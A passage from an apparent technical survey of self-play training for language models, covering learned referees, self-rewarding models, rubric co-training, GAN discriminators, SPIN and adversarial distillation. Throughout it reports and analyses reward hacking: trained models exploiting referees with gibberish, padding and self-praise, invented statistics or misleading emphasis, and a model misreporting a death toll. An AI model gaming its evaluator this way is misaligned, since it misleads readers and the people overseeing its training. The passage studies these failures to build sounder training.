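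The criterion a referee scores also affects whose taste its scores match. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's novelty scores helped predict the passage preferences of both experts and ordinary readers. Its scores for how well the wording suited the context matched only the ordinary readers' preferences.

### Contests between a model's own texts

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mostly Chinese writing tasks by comparing its texts with one another. For each task, the model writes a group of texts, and the training program picks one at random as the reference for that group. A frozen referee writes out principles and a critique, then compares every text with the reference. A text gets a reward of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise.

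If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every text gets the same reward. The program therefore drops a task when the total reward is above 60% of the group size or below -60%. In a group of 16, it keeps a task with 12 wins and 4 losses (a total of 8) but drops one with 13 wins and 3 losses (a total of 10).

The referee matched human preferences on only 57.5% of creative writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday writing pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A scalar reward model reached 64.7% and 62.8%, but training against it gave worse results, as the table shows. The scores in the column for Jia and colleagues' own test come from another reward model, trained on human preferences for the same prompts.

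| Model | WritingBench, a public benchmark | Jia and colleagues' own test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained against the scalar referee | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with pairwise contests | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model trained against the scalar referee began to write gibberish, but it still got the highest score on WritingBench, which uses a model as its judge. Its texts were 45% longer than those of the model trained with contests and contained about seven times as much unnecessary explanation and self-praise. The two models differed in both referee and training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which difference prevented the exploitation.

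Human readers judged a related pair of models that had already learned to write from examples. They preferred the model trained with contests to its untrained version in 47 cases and preferred the untrained version in 13, with 106 ties. They preferred the contest-trained model to the one trained with the scalar referee in 28 cases and the reverse in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit of contests was clearer in the automatic scores than in the readers' judgments.

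Later systems differ in whether they compare texts or score them. *UniCreative* (2026) also uses pairwise comparisons, while in *POLARIS* (2026) a large commercial model scores long stories on a detailed rubric at every training step. *POLARIS* adds human-written references and limits the maximum reward.

### Stories that become alike

A referee that scores one story at a time can't detect when all the stories become similar. If it gives stories set in a lighthouse an 8 and all others a 7, and one story in ten is set in a lighthouse, training can raise the average score from 7.1 to 8 by setting every story in one. Pairwise contests have the same problem, because if one style beats all the others, the equilibrium is to use only that style. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a referee could help detect this if developers asked it to assess variety across a set of texts, but most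 training doesn't include this step.

Variety can disappear even with a verifiable reward. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) started with a model that solved database problems in five styles. After GRPO training, most of its answers used the same style. This is partly because the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's own texts. If the starting model used each style a fifth of the time, and the texts within a style stayed the same, dropping four styles would produce a KL divergence of only log 5, or about 1.6.

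The alternative reverses the ratio and averages log[π_init(y | x)/π(y | x)] over the starting model's texts. This penalty grows without limit as the probability of any style approaches zero, and it preserved the five styles much better. Losing a style matters little in database work if the answers stay correct, but readers of fiction may want variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore rewards both basic quality and differences within a group of stories.

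Already-trained models often have strong stylistic habits. *Antislop* (2025) compared 2,000 creative texts by Gemma-3-12B with human writing and found the name Elara 85,513 times as often in the model's texts. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did. The largest ratios are so high partly because people rarely write those expressions. A name found once in a billion human words would reach Elara's ratio if the model used it about once every 12,000 words.

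But *SlopBench* (2026) found the output of every model it tested more diverse than the human texts used for comparison. Its measures and comparison texts differ from those in *Antislop*, so both results could be correct. For example, a model could use a wide vocabulary and still give many characters the same name. Readers also don't fully agree on what counts as "slop", the popular term for poor machine-written text. *SlopBench* notes low agreement among the people who labelled texts for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025). Neither *Antislop* nor *SlopBench* isolates the effect of a model referee, so we can't tell how much self-play adds to these habits.

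### Whose taste counts?

A referee that gives high scores to lighthouse stories is wrong only if the intended readers don't share that preference, whereas one that accepts a wrong sum is wrong for everyone. The same rise in a referee's scores could therefore be a real gain for lay readers and exploitation by experts' standards. We have to say whose preferences the referee was meant to represent before we can call the rise exploitation.

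Some failures don't depend on this choice. No group of readers wants the gibberish that Jia and colleagues' scalar referee rewarded. A program or a person can also check facts against a source without deciding whether a post is well written. For example, after training, one of El and Zou's models wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. But misleading emphasis and missing facts are harder to detect, and players could learn to use those instead.

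Nobody appears to have run self-play in persuasion or writing over many rounds while a fixed group of human readers judged texts from each round. El and Zou asked people only about models that had finished training, as did Jia and colleagues. We therefore don't know whether readers' approval would keep rising with the referee's score, level off, or eventually fall, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

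## Should the referee stay fixed or be trained along with the players?

Gao and colleagues kept their proxy reward models fixed while training a policy against them. El and Zou, and Jia and colleagues, also kept their referees fixed. A developer who sees players exploit a fixed referee could retrain it on the players' latest texts, much as a GAN retrains its discriminator. But those texts need labels, and in self-play the labels often come from the model itself, so the referee may learn to approve whatever the players write.

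A frozen referee can also stop distinguishing between the players' answers. Suppose it scores early essays on rent control between 3 and 8, but after many rounds of training it gives every new essay about a 9. GRPO learns nothing from equal scores. It also rescales any differences that remain, so a gap between 9.00 and 9.02 counts as much as a wide one, even though it may be meaningless.

### Models that judge themselves

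In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that a frozen one can't improve along with the player. They used one model as both player and referee. In each round, it writes several answers to a prompt and scores them by following written instructions. DPO trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model fills both roles in the next round. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the model-judged AlpacaEval 2.0. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became better at judging.

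In this method, DPO trains the model only on answers. The referee changes because it shares the player's weights, and the change isn't always an improvement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method with a length control and compared the referee's verdicts with human ones. They agreed 63.0% of the time after the first round, then 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. Over the same four rounds, the answers' average score on MT-Bench, another model-judged benchmark, rose from 7.91 to 8.03.

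*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* therefore adds a third role, in which the model evaluates its own judgments, and uses DPO to train it on better and worse judgments as well as on answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the reason for training the referee too: feedback from a referee that stops improving reaches a limit, and players learn to exploit that referee. But the same model still supplies all the labels, so if it mistakes invented statistics for real evidence when judging an essay, it will probably also give a high rating to a judgment that praises them.

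The referee's written instructions can also contain errors, and retraining doesn't remove them. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a five-point scoring prompt that follows the self-rewarding method. The prompt awards the fourth point only if the answer is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, so a good newspaper essay would not earn it.

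### Gains that shrink or reverse

The gains from self-rewarding can fade or reverse within a few rounds. *CREAM* (2024) tries to prevent this by adding a training term that favours consistent rewards from one round to the next. These are its results with Llama-3, as percentages of correct answers on tests with an answer key.

| Test | Start | Self-rewarding, round 1 | Self-rewarding, round 2 | CREAM, round 1 | CREAM, round 2 |
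|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.1 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| SIQA | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

Plain self-rewarding's scores fell on four of the five tests in the second round, but by less than one point each. Both methods in the table calculate rewards from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. When the model instead scored answers by following a prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, its accuracy fell below the starting level on four tests, and by 6 points on OpenBookQA. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

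Consistency helped on these tests, but a referee can be consistently wrong, for example by scoring indignant essays higher in every round.

Wang and colleagues found another reason for fading gains. The worst answer in each group improves along with the best, until the two are hard to tell apart. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold during training. The direction of a DPO update depends on the difference

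∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x),

where each term is the change in the weights that would make that answer more probable. If the two answers are nearly the same, the terms nearly cancel, and the model learns little from the pair.

Their remedy uses answers from different stages of training. The current model and the starting model each write seven answers, the current model scores all 14, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the loser in a training pair. A temporary copy of the current model trains on these pairs and writes seven more answers. If the best of these beats the current model's best, it becomes the winner in the pair.

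With Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of this method reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4o. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding took about as much computation and reached 19.7%. The old losing answers seem to matter most, since four rounds without the temporary copy still reached 29.1%. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary self-rewarding.

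Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own scores with those of Auto-J, a separate referee that didn't train with the player. A 6-billion-parameter Auto-J gave about the same results as self-judging, and a 13-billion-parameter one did clearly better. So a good frozen referee beat one that changed with the player, at least over a few rounds. It may take more rounds than that before a frozen referee can no longer tell the player's outputs apart.

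### What happens without outside labels

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. In their mathematical model, the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy π_t gives it. Training maximises this reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from π_t, and the solution is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + β).

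With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model can write only three essays, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After one round these become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and after two rounds 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2%.

This calculation doesn't depend on which essay is best. Fu and colleagues define failure as giving the most probable answer a probability of one half or less, so success means that the model has become confident in that answer. This is useful if the answer is usually correct, which *R-Zero* also assumes when it takes a majority vote. For essays, success would mean writing the same one almost every time. The proof doesn't cover referees that score by following instructions, which may detect faults that the player's probabilities don't reflect.

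### Labels from how the answers were made

*J-Zero* trains the referee on pairs whose order doesn't come from the referee's own scores. The challenger and solver start from the same Qwen3 model. The referee is a separate Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on preference data, as in Language Self-Play.

In each round, the challenger first trains for five steps. It gets a higher reward for tasks on which the solver's answers score badly, and is penalized for repetition and wrong formatting. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the tasks where its scores vary most. Finally, the referee trains for eight steps on equal numbers of two kinds of pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

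In a role-asymmetry pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the label ranks the solver's answer higher. The reasoning is that training rewards the solver for good answers and the challenger only for hard tasks. In a subtask-amplification pair, the challenger splits a task into three to five parts, which for a travel plan might be transport, hotels and daily activities. The solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The label ranks the combined answer above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

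With the first kind, the referee sees answers that are worse than the solver's usual ones, and with the second it is meant to see better ones. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter players, averaged over benchmarks.

| Version | Tasks with a checkable answer | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen referee | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Trained referee, role-asymmetry pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
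| Trained referee, amplification pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Trained referee, both kinds | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The frozen referee produced about 82% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. It kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full version improved through all ten. Ten rounds are only 150 solver steps, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in much longer training.

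The referee also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better answer is plainer, and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on pairs where the better answer is more elaborate. This is good evidence that training didn't just make the referee score polished text higher.

### How often the labels were right

To check the labels, *J-Zero* had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each pair of answers in both orders, and left out ties. At first, Claude preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of the role-asymmetry pairs, but this share fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. In the amplification pairs, it preferred the combined answer 21.1% of the time in the first round. That share stayed below half for three rounds and later rose to 70–80%.

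The two kinds were equally common, so only about 54% of the first round's labels were right by Claude's standard, assuming similar numbers of ties. By the fourth round, the labels were mostly right for both kinds, and the frozen version was starting to fall behind. *J-Zero* attributes this gap to the solver reaching the limit of what the frozen referee could distinguish. Better labels for the trained referee could also explain it. Delaying the amplification pairs until the fourth round would help to separate the two explanations.

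The labels also depend indirectly on the referee. If the solver learns to invent statistics because they raise its scores, and the challenger's essays contain none, the role-asymmetry label still marks the solver's essay as better. Training on that label makes the referee score invented statistics even higher.

The evidence for the open-ended gains also has weaknesses. Other models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, graded the answers on all the open-ended benchmarks. About two thirds of the average gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.22 to 28.56. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it rose only from 0.90 to 2.20. For every method, training ended once either benchmark average began to fall, and the reported model was the last one before the fall, so the final scores could be partly due to luck.

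The choice of starting referee mattered nearly as much as training it. With a frozen 3-billion-parameter Skywork model as the referee, the open-ended score was 19.58, 3.2 points higher than with the larger frozen model. Training the larger referee added 4.4 points, and training the smaller one added 2.8. With Llama-3.2-3B as the player, the whole method raised the open-ended score only from 16.97 to 17.32. Training the referee helped in both direct comparisons, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

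### Retraining only the rubric

A developer can also keep the scoring model frozen and train the model that writes its criteria. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, use Qwen3-8B as both player and rubric writer, while a frozen Qwen3-1.7B scores the answers. The player trains for 50 steps, then the rubric writer for 50, and so on. For a question q with a better answer a⁺ and a worse answer a⁻, a rubric r earns

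0.7 × [J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)] + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0),

where J is the frozen model's score. The rubric therefore earns more if it helps the small model separate the two answers. One way of making pairs takes a current answer as a⁺ and an answer from an earlier stage of training as a⁻.

The player averaged 69.3% across 12 benchmarks when the rubric writer trained along with it. It averaged at most 68.3% when the rubric writer was trained first and then frozen, and 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. Training against a frozen Skywork reward model gave 59.7%, although that model was far better at picking the preferred answer on standard tests of referees.

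Eleven of the 12 benchmarks have checkable answers. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended one, the co-trained rubrics scored 42.2%, compared with 45.9% for the untrained Qwen's rubrics and 45.5% for GPT-4.1's. The benefit of co-evolution therefore didn't extend to the task most like an essay.

A change in the rubrics may explain this. With training, the share of criteria containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One mathematics rubric, for example, required "the correct maximum area of 144". As in *SCOPE*, such criteria make grading easy for a small model, but they work better for checking facts than for judging arguments.

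Treating later answers as better is also risky. If players have started to invent statistics, their current essays contain more made-up figures than their old ones. A criterion such as "supports each claim with specific figures" would then separate the new essays from the old ones well, and the rubric writer would earn a high reward for helping the players exploit the referee.

### Playing and judging with the same weights

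Self-rewarding models use the same weights to write and to judge, so training for one job can affect the other. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) looked for this effect in a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They trained one version only to solve problems and another to also compare programs and repair failed ones. In the second version, all three tasks updated the same small set of added weights.

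After five rounds, the second version's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.082, about 34 times the first version's 0.0024. By the sixth round, the average length of the programs it wrote in training had fallen from 185 tokens to 86. Its success rate on the training problems had risen from 59% to 70%, but its score on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, had fallen from 79.6% before any training to 77.4%.

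This is weak evidence about referees. Unit tests set the reward throughout, so no learned referee could drift or be exploited. Comparing programs had a twentieth of the weight of repairing them, so repair more likely caused the changes. The second version also received more updates, and the HumanEval difference is about four problems in a single run. In *EVOLM*, by contrast, using separate models for the player and the rubric writer gave the same average as using one, so sharing weights may cause trouble in some cases but not in all.

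### Slow updates and resets

With language models, it's hard to tell whether the players have stopped improving, the referee has drifted, or the texts have all become alike. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a world small enough to measure all three exactly. Each text is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, which gives 4,096 possible texts, and each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the referee. The player and referee are small neural networks, and the referee starts out partly right.

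When the referee was updated after every player update, true quality rose in the first round and then hardly changed, but the referee's scores kept rising. By the third round, the player was writing almost the same text every time. The table gives the final averages. Agreement is the rank correlation between the referee's scores and true quality, where 1 is perfect.

| Referee | True quality | Agreement |
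|---|---|---|
| Updated after every player update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated after every ten player updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with true labels for a small sample | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Reset towards its starting state at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Several referees averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Corrected with true quality throughout | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The frozen referee stayed more accurate than the fast one but didn't lead to much better texts. Slower updates helped more, probably because the player could try more kinds of text before the referee changed. Resets helped in some runs and disrupted others.

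Sarr tried several settings for most of the remedies and reported the best, which makes them look better than they are, and one bad run among five lowered the average for fast updates. The small differences in the middle of the table may therefore not be reliable. The referee with constant access to true quality has a much clearer lead, though Sarr treats it as an upper bound and not a practical method. Sarr meant the small sample of true labels to imitate *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, but the model in that method has no true labels to correct itself with.

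*EVOLM* partly tests this in real language models by varying how often training switches between the player and the rubric writer. It averaged 67.9% when switching every two steps, 69.3% every 50 steps, and 68.7% every 100 steps. Both always trained for equally long, so these results show the effect of how long each stays fixed, but not whether the referee should learn more slowly than the player. *J-Zero* trains the referee for fewer steps than the solver and at half the learning rate, but no experiment varies the referee's speed.

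### A referee trained on the truth

A 2026 rerun of Irving and colleagues' pixel game compared frozen referees with ones that learned from the true answer. The referee saw only four of the 36 squares in an image, chosen by the players. The players picked at random among their best options, a method called quantilization, and the experiment varied how many options they picked from. More options meant weaker optimisation.

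With a frozen referee, a lone consultant's answers became less accurate as it optimised harder, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate prevented most of this loss. At full optimisation strength, accuracy under debate was between 4 points below and 2 points above accuracy with randomly chosen squares.

The other referees trained on the true label of each image while the players adapted to them. On handwritten digits, where these referees could also see the players' answers, consultancy reached 94.4% accuracy and the best form of debate 94.1%. An opponent made almost no difference to accuracy once the referee had learned how players choose evidence. Debate may therefore have helped the frozen referee mainly by limiting how much players could exploit it, which retraining did just as well.

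But the players in this game searched for their best moves and had no weights to train, so they couldn't lose variety as Sarr's player did. Every image also had a true label, which an essay doesn't have.

### When retraining is worth the risk

The source of the labels seems to matter most. Training on true labels worked in both small worlds. In the comparison with Auto-J, a model's own labels did no better than a frozen referee, and did worse than a strong one. *J-Zero*'s labels fall between these two kinds, because they add some information the referee lacks but are often wrong. Another model checked them across all kinds of tasks, so we don't know how often readers would agree with them about essays.

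Updating the referee slowly limits how much harm bad labels can do in one round and gives a developer time to notice them, but it doesn't correct the labels. If every batch trains the referee to reward invented statistics, a referee that trains a tenth as often will still learn to reward them, only later.

Even good labels can't correct a fault that every text shares. If all the current essays invent statistics, no pair includes one that doesn't, so the referee can't learn to prefer honest essays. Keeping older essays in the training data would restore the contrast. But the older essay shouldn't always be labeled worse, as it is when *EVOLM* pairs texts from different times, because then every change in the players' writing counts as an improvement. Someone other than the referee has to decide which changes made the essays better.

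For persuasion and writing, a frozen referee is the safer default over a few rounds. When its scores stop separating good essays from bad ones, a developer can stop training the players or retrain the referee on new labels. Retraining makes sense if readers have confirmed a sample of those labels and the essays still differ in the ways that matter.

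## What do GAN discriminators teach about learned referees?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) retrain their referee throughout training. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains two neural networks against each other. The player is a generator that makes images from random noise, and the referee is a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image came from a collection of real ones. The generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images. The discriminator's training labels are always right, and nobody has to confirm them, because the training program keeps track of which images came from the collection and which the generator made.

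### What the best discriminator measures

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate for an example x, and G(z) what the generator makes from noise z. The game is

min over G, max over D of E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first term rises when D gives real examples a probability near 1, and the second when it gives generated ones a probability near 0. To find the best discriminator against a fixed generator, take a single x. If it has probability p_data among real examples and p_g among generated ones, it contributes

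p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is p_data/D − p_g/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_g(x)].

Here is the formula applied to invented shares of the three essay styles from the first section.

| Style | Share of human essays | Share of generated essays | Best discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, anecdote | 50% | 20% | 0.71 |
| B, statistics | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
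| C, indignation | 20% | 50% | 0.29 |

The generator gains by writing more anecdotes and less indignation. Once its shares of each match those in human essays, the best discriminator gives every essay a 0.5 probability of being human-written. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the game's only solution if both networks can represent any function. They note that the proof doesn't cover real networks, which have limited capacity.

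The best discriminator scores a style by dividing its share of human essays by the sum of its shares of human and generated essays. A style that makes up 1% of human essays and 3% of generated ones scores 0.25, however good the essays are. But an up-to-date discriminator also penalises sameness, which a frozen referee that favours lighthouse stories doesn't do. If anecdotes made up half of human essays and all of the generated ones, they would score 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33, and the two styles missing from the generator's output would score 1.

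### How GAN training fails

A discriminator can become so accurate that the generator learns little from it. The discriminator gives a generated image a raw score s, and D = σ(s) is its estimated probability that the image is real. If the generator minimises log(1 − D), the derivative with respect to s is −D, so when the discriminator is 99% sure that an image is fake, the gradient has a magnitude of only 0.01. The generator therefore learns least when its images are easiest to identify as fake. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that it maximise log D instead, which keeps the same equilibrium but makes the derivative 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same image.

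The generator can also collapse, producing nearly the same output from many noise inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "the Helvetica scenario" and warn that it happens when the generator trains too much between discriminator updates. In the essay example, a discriminator fixed at the values in the table would reward a generator that wrote only anecdotes. In Sarr's toy world, by contrast, there was more variety when the referee changed slowly, but that referee had no supply of true labels.

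If the discriminator catches up after a collapse, the generator may move to another style, and the discriminator follows it again. This third failure, called cycling, can occur in a GAN with only two parameters.

### A cycle worked by hand

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduced the Dirac-GAN, in which all the real data are the number 0. The generator always outputs one number, θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely generated". θ can represent how much more indignant the generator's essays are than human ones, and ψ how strongly the discriminator treats indignation as a sign of machine writing.

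With the simplest loss that their analysis allows, the discriminator tries to increase ψθ and the generator tries to decrease it. If both take steps of size 0.5 at the same time, the updates are

θ_new = θ − 0.5ψ and ψ_new = ψ + 0.5θ.

Mescheder and colleagues also studied a penalty of (γ/2)ψ² on the discriminator, which discourages steep scores. With γ = 1, the second update becomes ψ_new = ψ + 0.5(θ − ψ). The table shows both versions from the same starting point.

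| Step | θ | ψ | θ with penalty | ψ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −2.17 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| 8 | −2.06 | −1.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Without the penalty, the essays are close to human ones at step 3, but by then the discriminator counts indignation so heavily against an essay that the generator overshoots and becomes too mild. By step 7 the discriminator treats mildness as the sign of a generated essay, and the generator reverses direction. The distance from the equilibrium, where both numbers are 0, grows by about 12% per step. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't remove the cycle, since with infinitely small steps θ² + ψ² stays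 constant and the pair circles forever. Mescheder and colleagues also saw stable cycles when the two networks updated in turn rather than simultaneously.

This happens because nothing in the game pulls ψ back to zero. When θ is 0, the product ψθ is 0 whatever ψ is, so the discriminator can keep a large, useless ψ without increasing its loss. The penalty adds to the loss when ψ is large. After six steps, the distance from equilibrium is 0.42 with the penalty and 1.95 without it. With the original GAN loss, adding random noise to the samples has a similar effect. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties of this kind also make more general GANs converge if they start near an equilibrium and meet some technical conditions. In their image experiments, training soon collapsed without a penalty but stayed stable with one.

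Replaying old samples is another way to counter the cycle. If the discriminator keeps training on the generator's earlier essays, it can learn that the overly indignant ones and the overly mild ones both came from a machine. A language model can represent this pattern, but the Dirac-GAN's discriminator can't, because its score is a straight line that must fall in one direction if it rises in the other.

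### From pixels to words

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that GANs couldn't model discrete data, which includes text. With images, the training program can calculate how the discriminator's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and use the result to adjust the generator. A word such as "rent" has no slightly changed version, so the program can't calculate derivatives from the score back to the generator's weights through the words the generator picks.

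Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as a reward, as in the policy-gradient methods described earlier. The discriminator can judge only complete texts, so SeqGAN estimates the value of each word by rollouts. It lets the generator finish the text several times from that point and averages the scores. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, writes the loss for a text with words x_t as

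−Σ_t R_t log P(x_t | preceding words),

where R_t is the expected discriminator score of texts that continue from x_t. Suppose the generator has written "The rent cap" and picks "reduced". If four completions score 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the word earns 0.6. If completions after "raised" average 0.2, that word gets a third of the reinforcement. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in a text the same advantage. The finer signal is expensive, because a 20-word sentence with 16 rollouts per word needs about 320 completions.

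Early papers on language GANs reported better samples than those from ordinary language models, but the comparison was misleading. A language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly it favours likely words. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, halving the temperature changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering the temperature usually makes the text better but less varied. A GAN that has lost variety may therefore look better than a language model at its normal temperature, even if the language model's text would be just as good at a lower temperature.

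*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared GANs with models trained only to predict the next word of human text, varying the temperature to measure their quality at equal diversity. The next-word models had the better trade-off between quality and diversity on every measure used. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), the GAN narrowed the gap considerably and did slightly better on one measure of overall consistency, though other scores still suggested that ordinary models wrote more varied text. These were small models by today's standards, but the same objection applies to any player trained against a referee, since its higher scores may reflect a loss of variety that changing the temperature would have produced without that training.

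### SPIN: the player's old self as generator

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) brought a GAN-like game to modern language models under the name SPIN. Each round uses the DPO formula given earlier, but the winner in every pair is a human-written answer and the loser is an answer by the model from the previous round. The old model plays the generator. The new model plays the discriminator, and its score for a text is

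β log[π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)].

Training raises this score for human answers and lowers it for the old model's answers. The method needs no separate referee network, because raising the score of human answers also makes the model more likely to write them. The trained model then serves as the generator in the next round.

The essay table shows why the game stops at the human distribution. Suppose the old model writes 20% anecdote and 50% indignation, against 50% and 20% for people. The pair "human anecdote beats generated indignation" then makes up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the training data, and the reverse pair only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so training favours anecdote. Once the shares match, each of these pairs makes up 10%. For a score difference m between the two styles, the average loss over both orders is

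−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. The new model's best move is to stay the same as the old one. This holds for any two texts, so a model that matches the human distribution has no reason to change.

In the reported experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 200,000 conversations was trained further on 50,000 answers it had generated itself. After one round, the model performed about as well as one trained by DPO on 62,000 new examples, and after the second it did better on most of the tests. However, this training can't improve the model beyond the equilibrium, where its answers match the human data. If one human essay in ten contains an invented statistic, a model at equilibrium will invent statistics at the same rate.

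### A discriminator between student and teacher

Developers often want a small model to learn from a larger commercial one whose text they can see but whose internal probabilities they can't. They usually train the small model, the student, to reproduce the larger teacher's answers word for word. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead trained the student against a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, the discriminator scores each one, and GRPO trains the student on those scores. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above each of the eight, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

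The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the training used 200,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o scored the results on held-out prompts, giving the teacher 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Word-for-word imitation | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The largest student outscored its teacher, which should make us cautious about the scores. Its answers averaged 439 tokens against the teacher's 329, and GPT-4o was told to rate the level of detail. Ye and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers weren't too long. Their human evaluation is better evidence. In almost all comparisons, people preferred the discriminator-trained student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

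Ye and colleagues also compared their discriminator with a frozen one on this open-ended task. They trained the frozen version on the student's early answers for two passes over the data, then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps against it, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Answer length did not grow out of control when the discriminator kept learning. This is stronger evidence for retraining than most self-play experiments offer, and it depends on a fresh comparison with the teacher at every step.

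The balance between the two networks mattered, as in image GANs. Both normally warm up for one pass over the data. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling the two sources apart too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below plain imitation. Replacing the smallest student's discriminator with one more than twice as large lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

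Several papers take up the same problem. *SODA* (2026) proposes a method that relies only partly on the student's current answers, while *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works within the adversarial approach. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is now turning the discriminator's scores into advantages, because GRPO discards how far the student's answers all fall short of the teacher's. It also describes an alternative in which the teacher grades the student's answers throughout training, but this requires many more calls to an expensive model.

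### Learning to reason from examples

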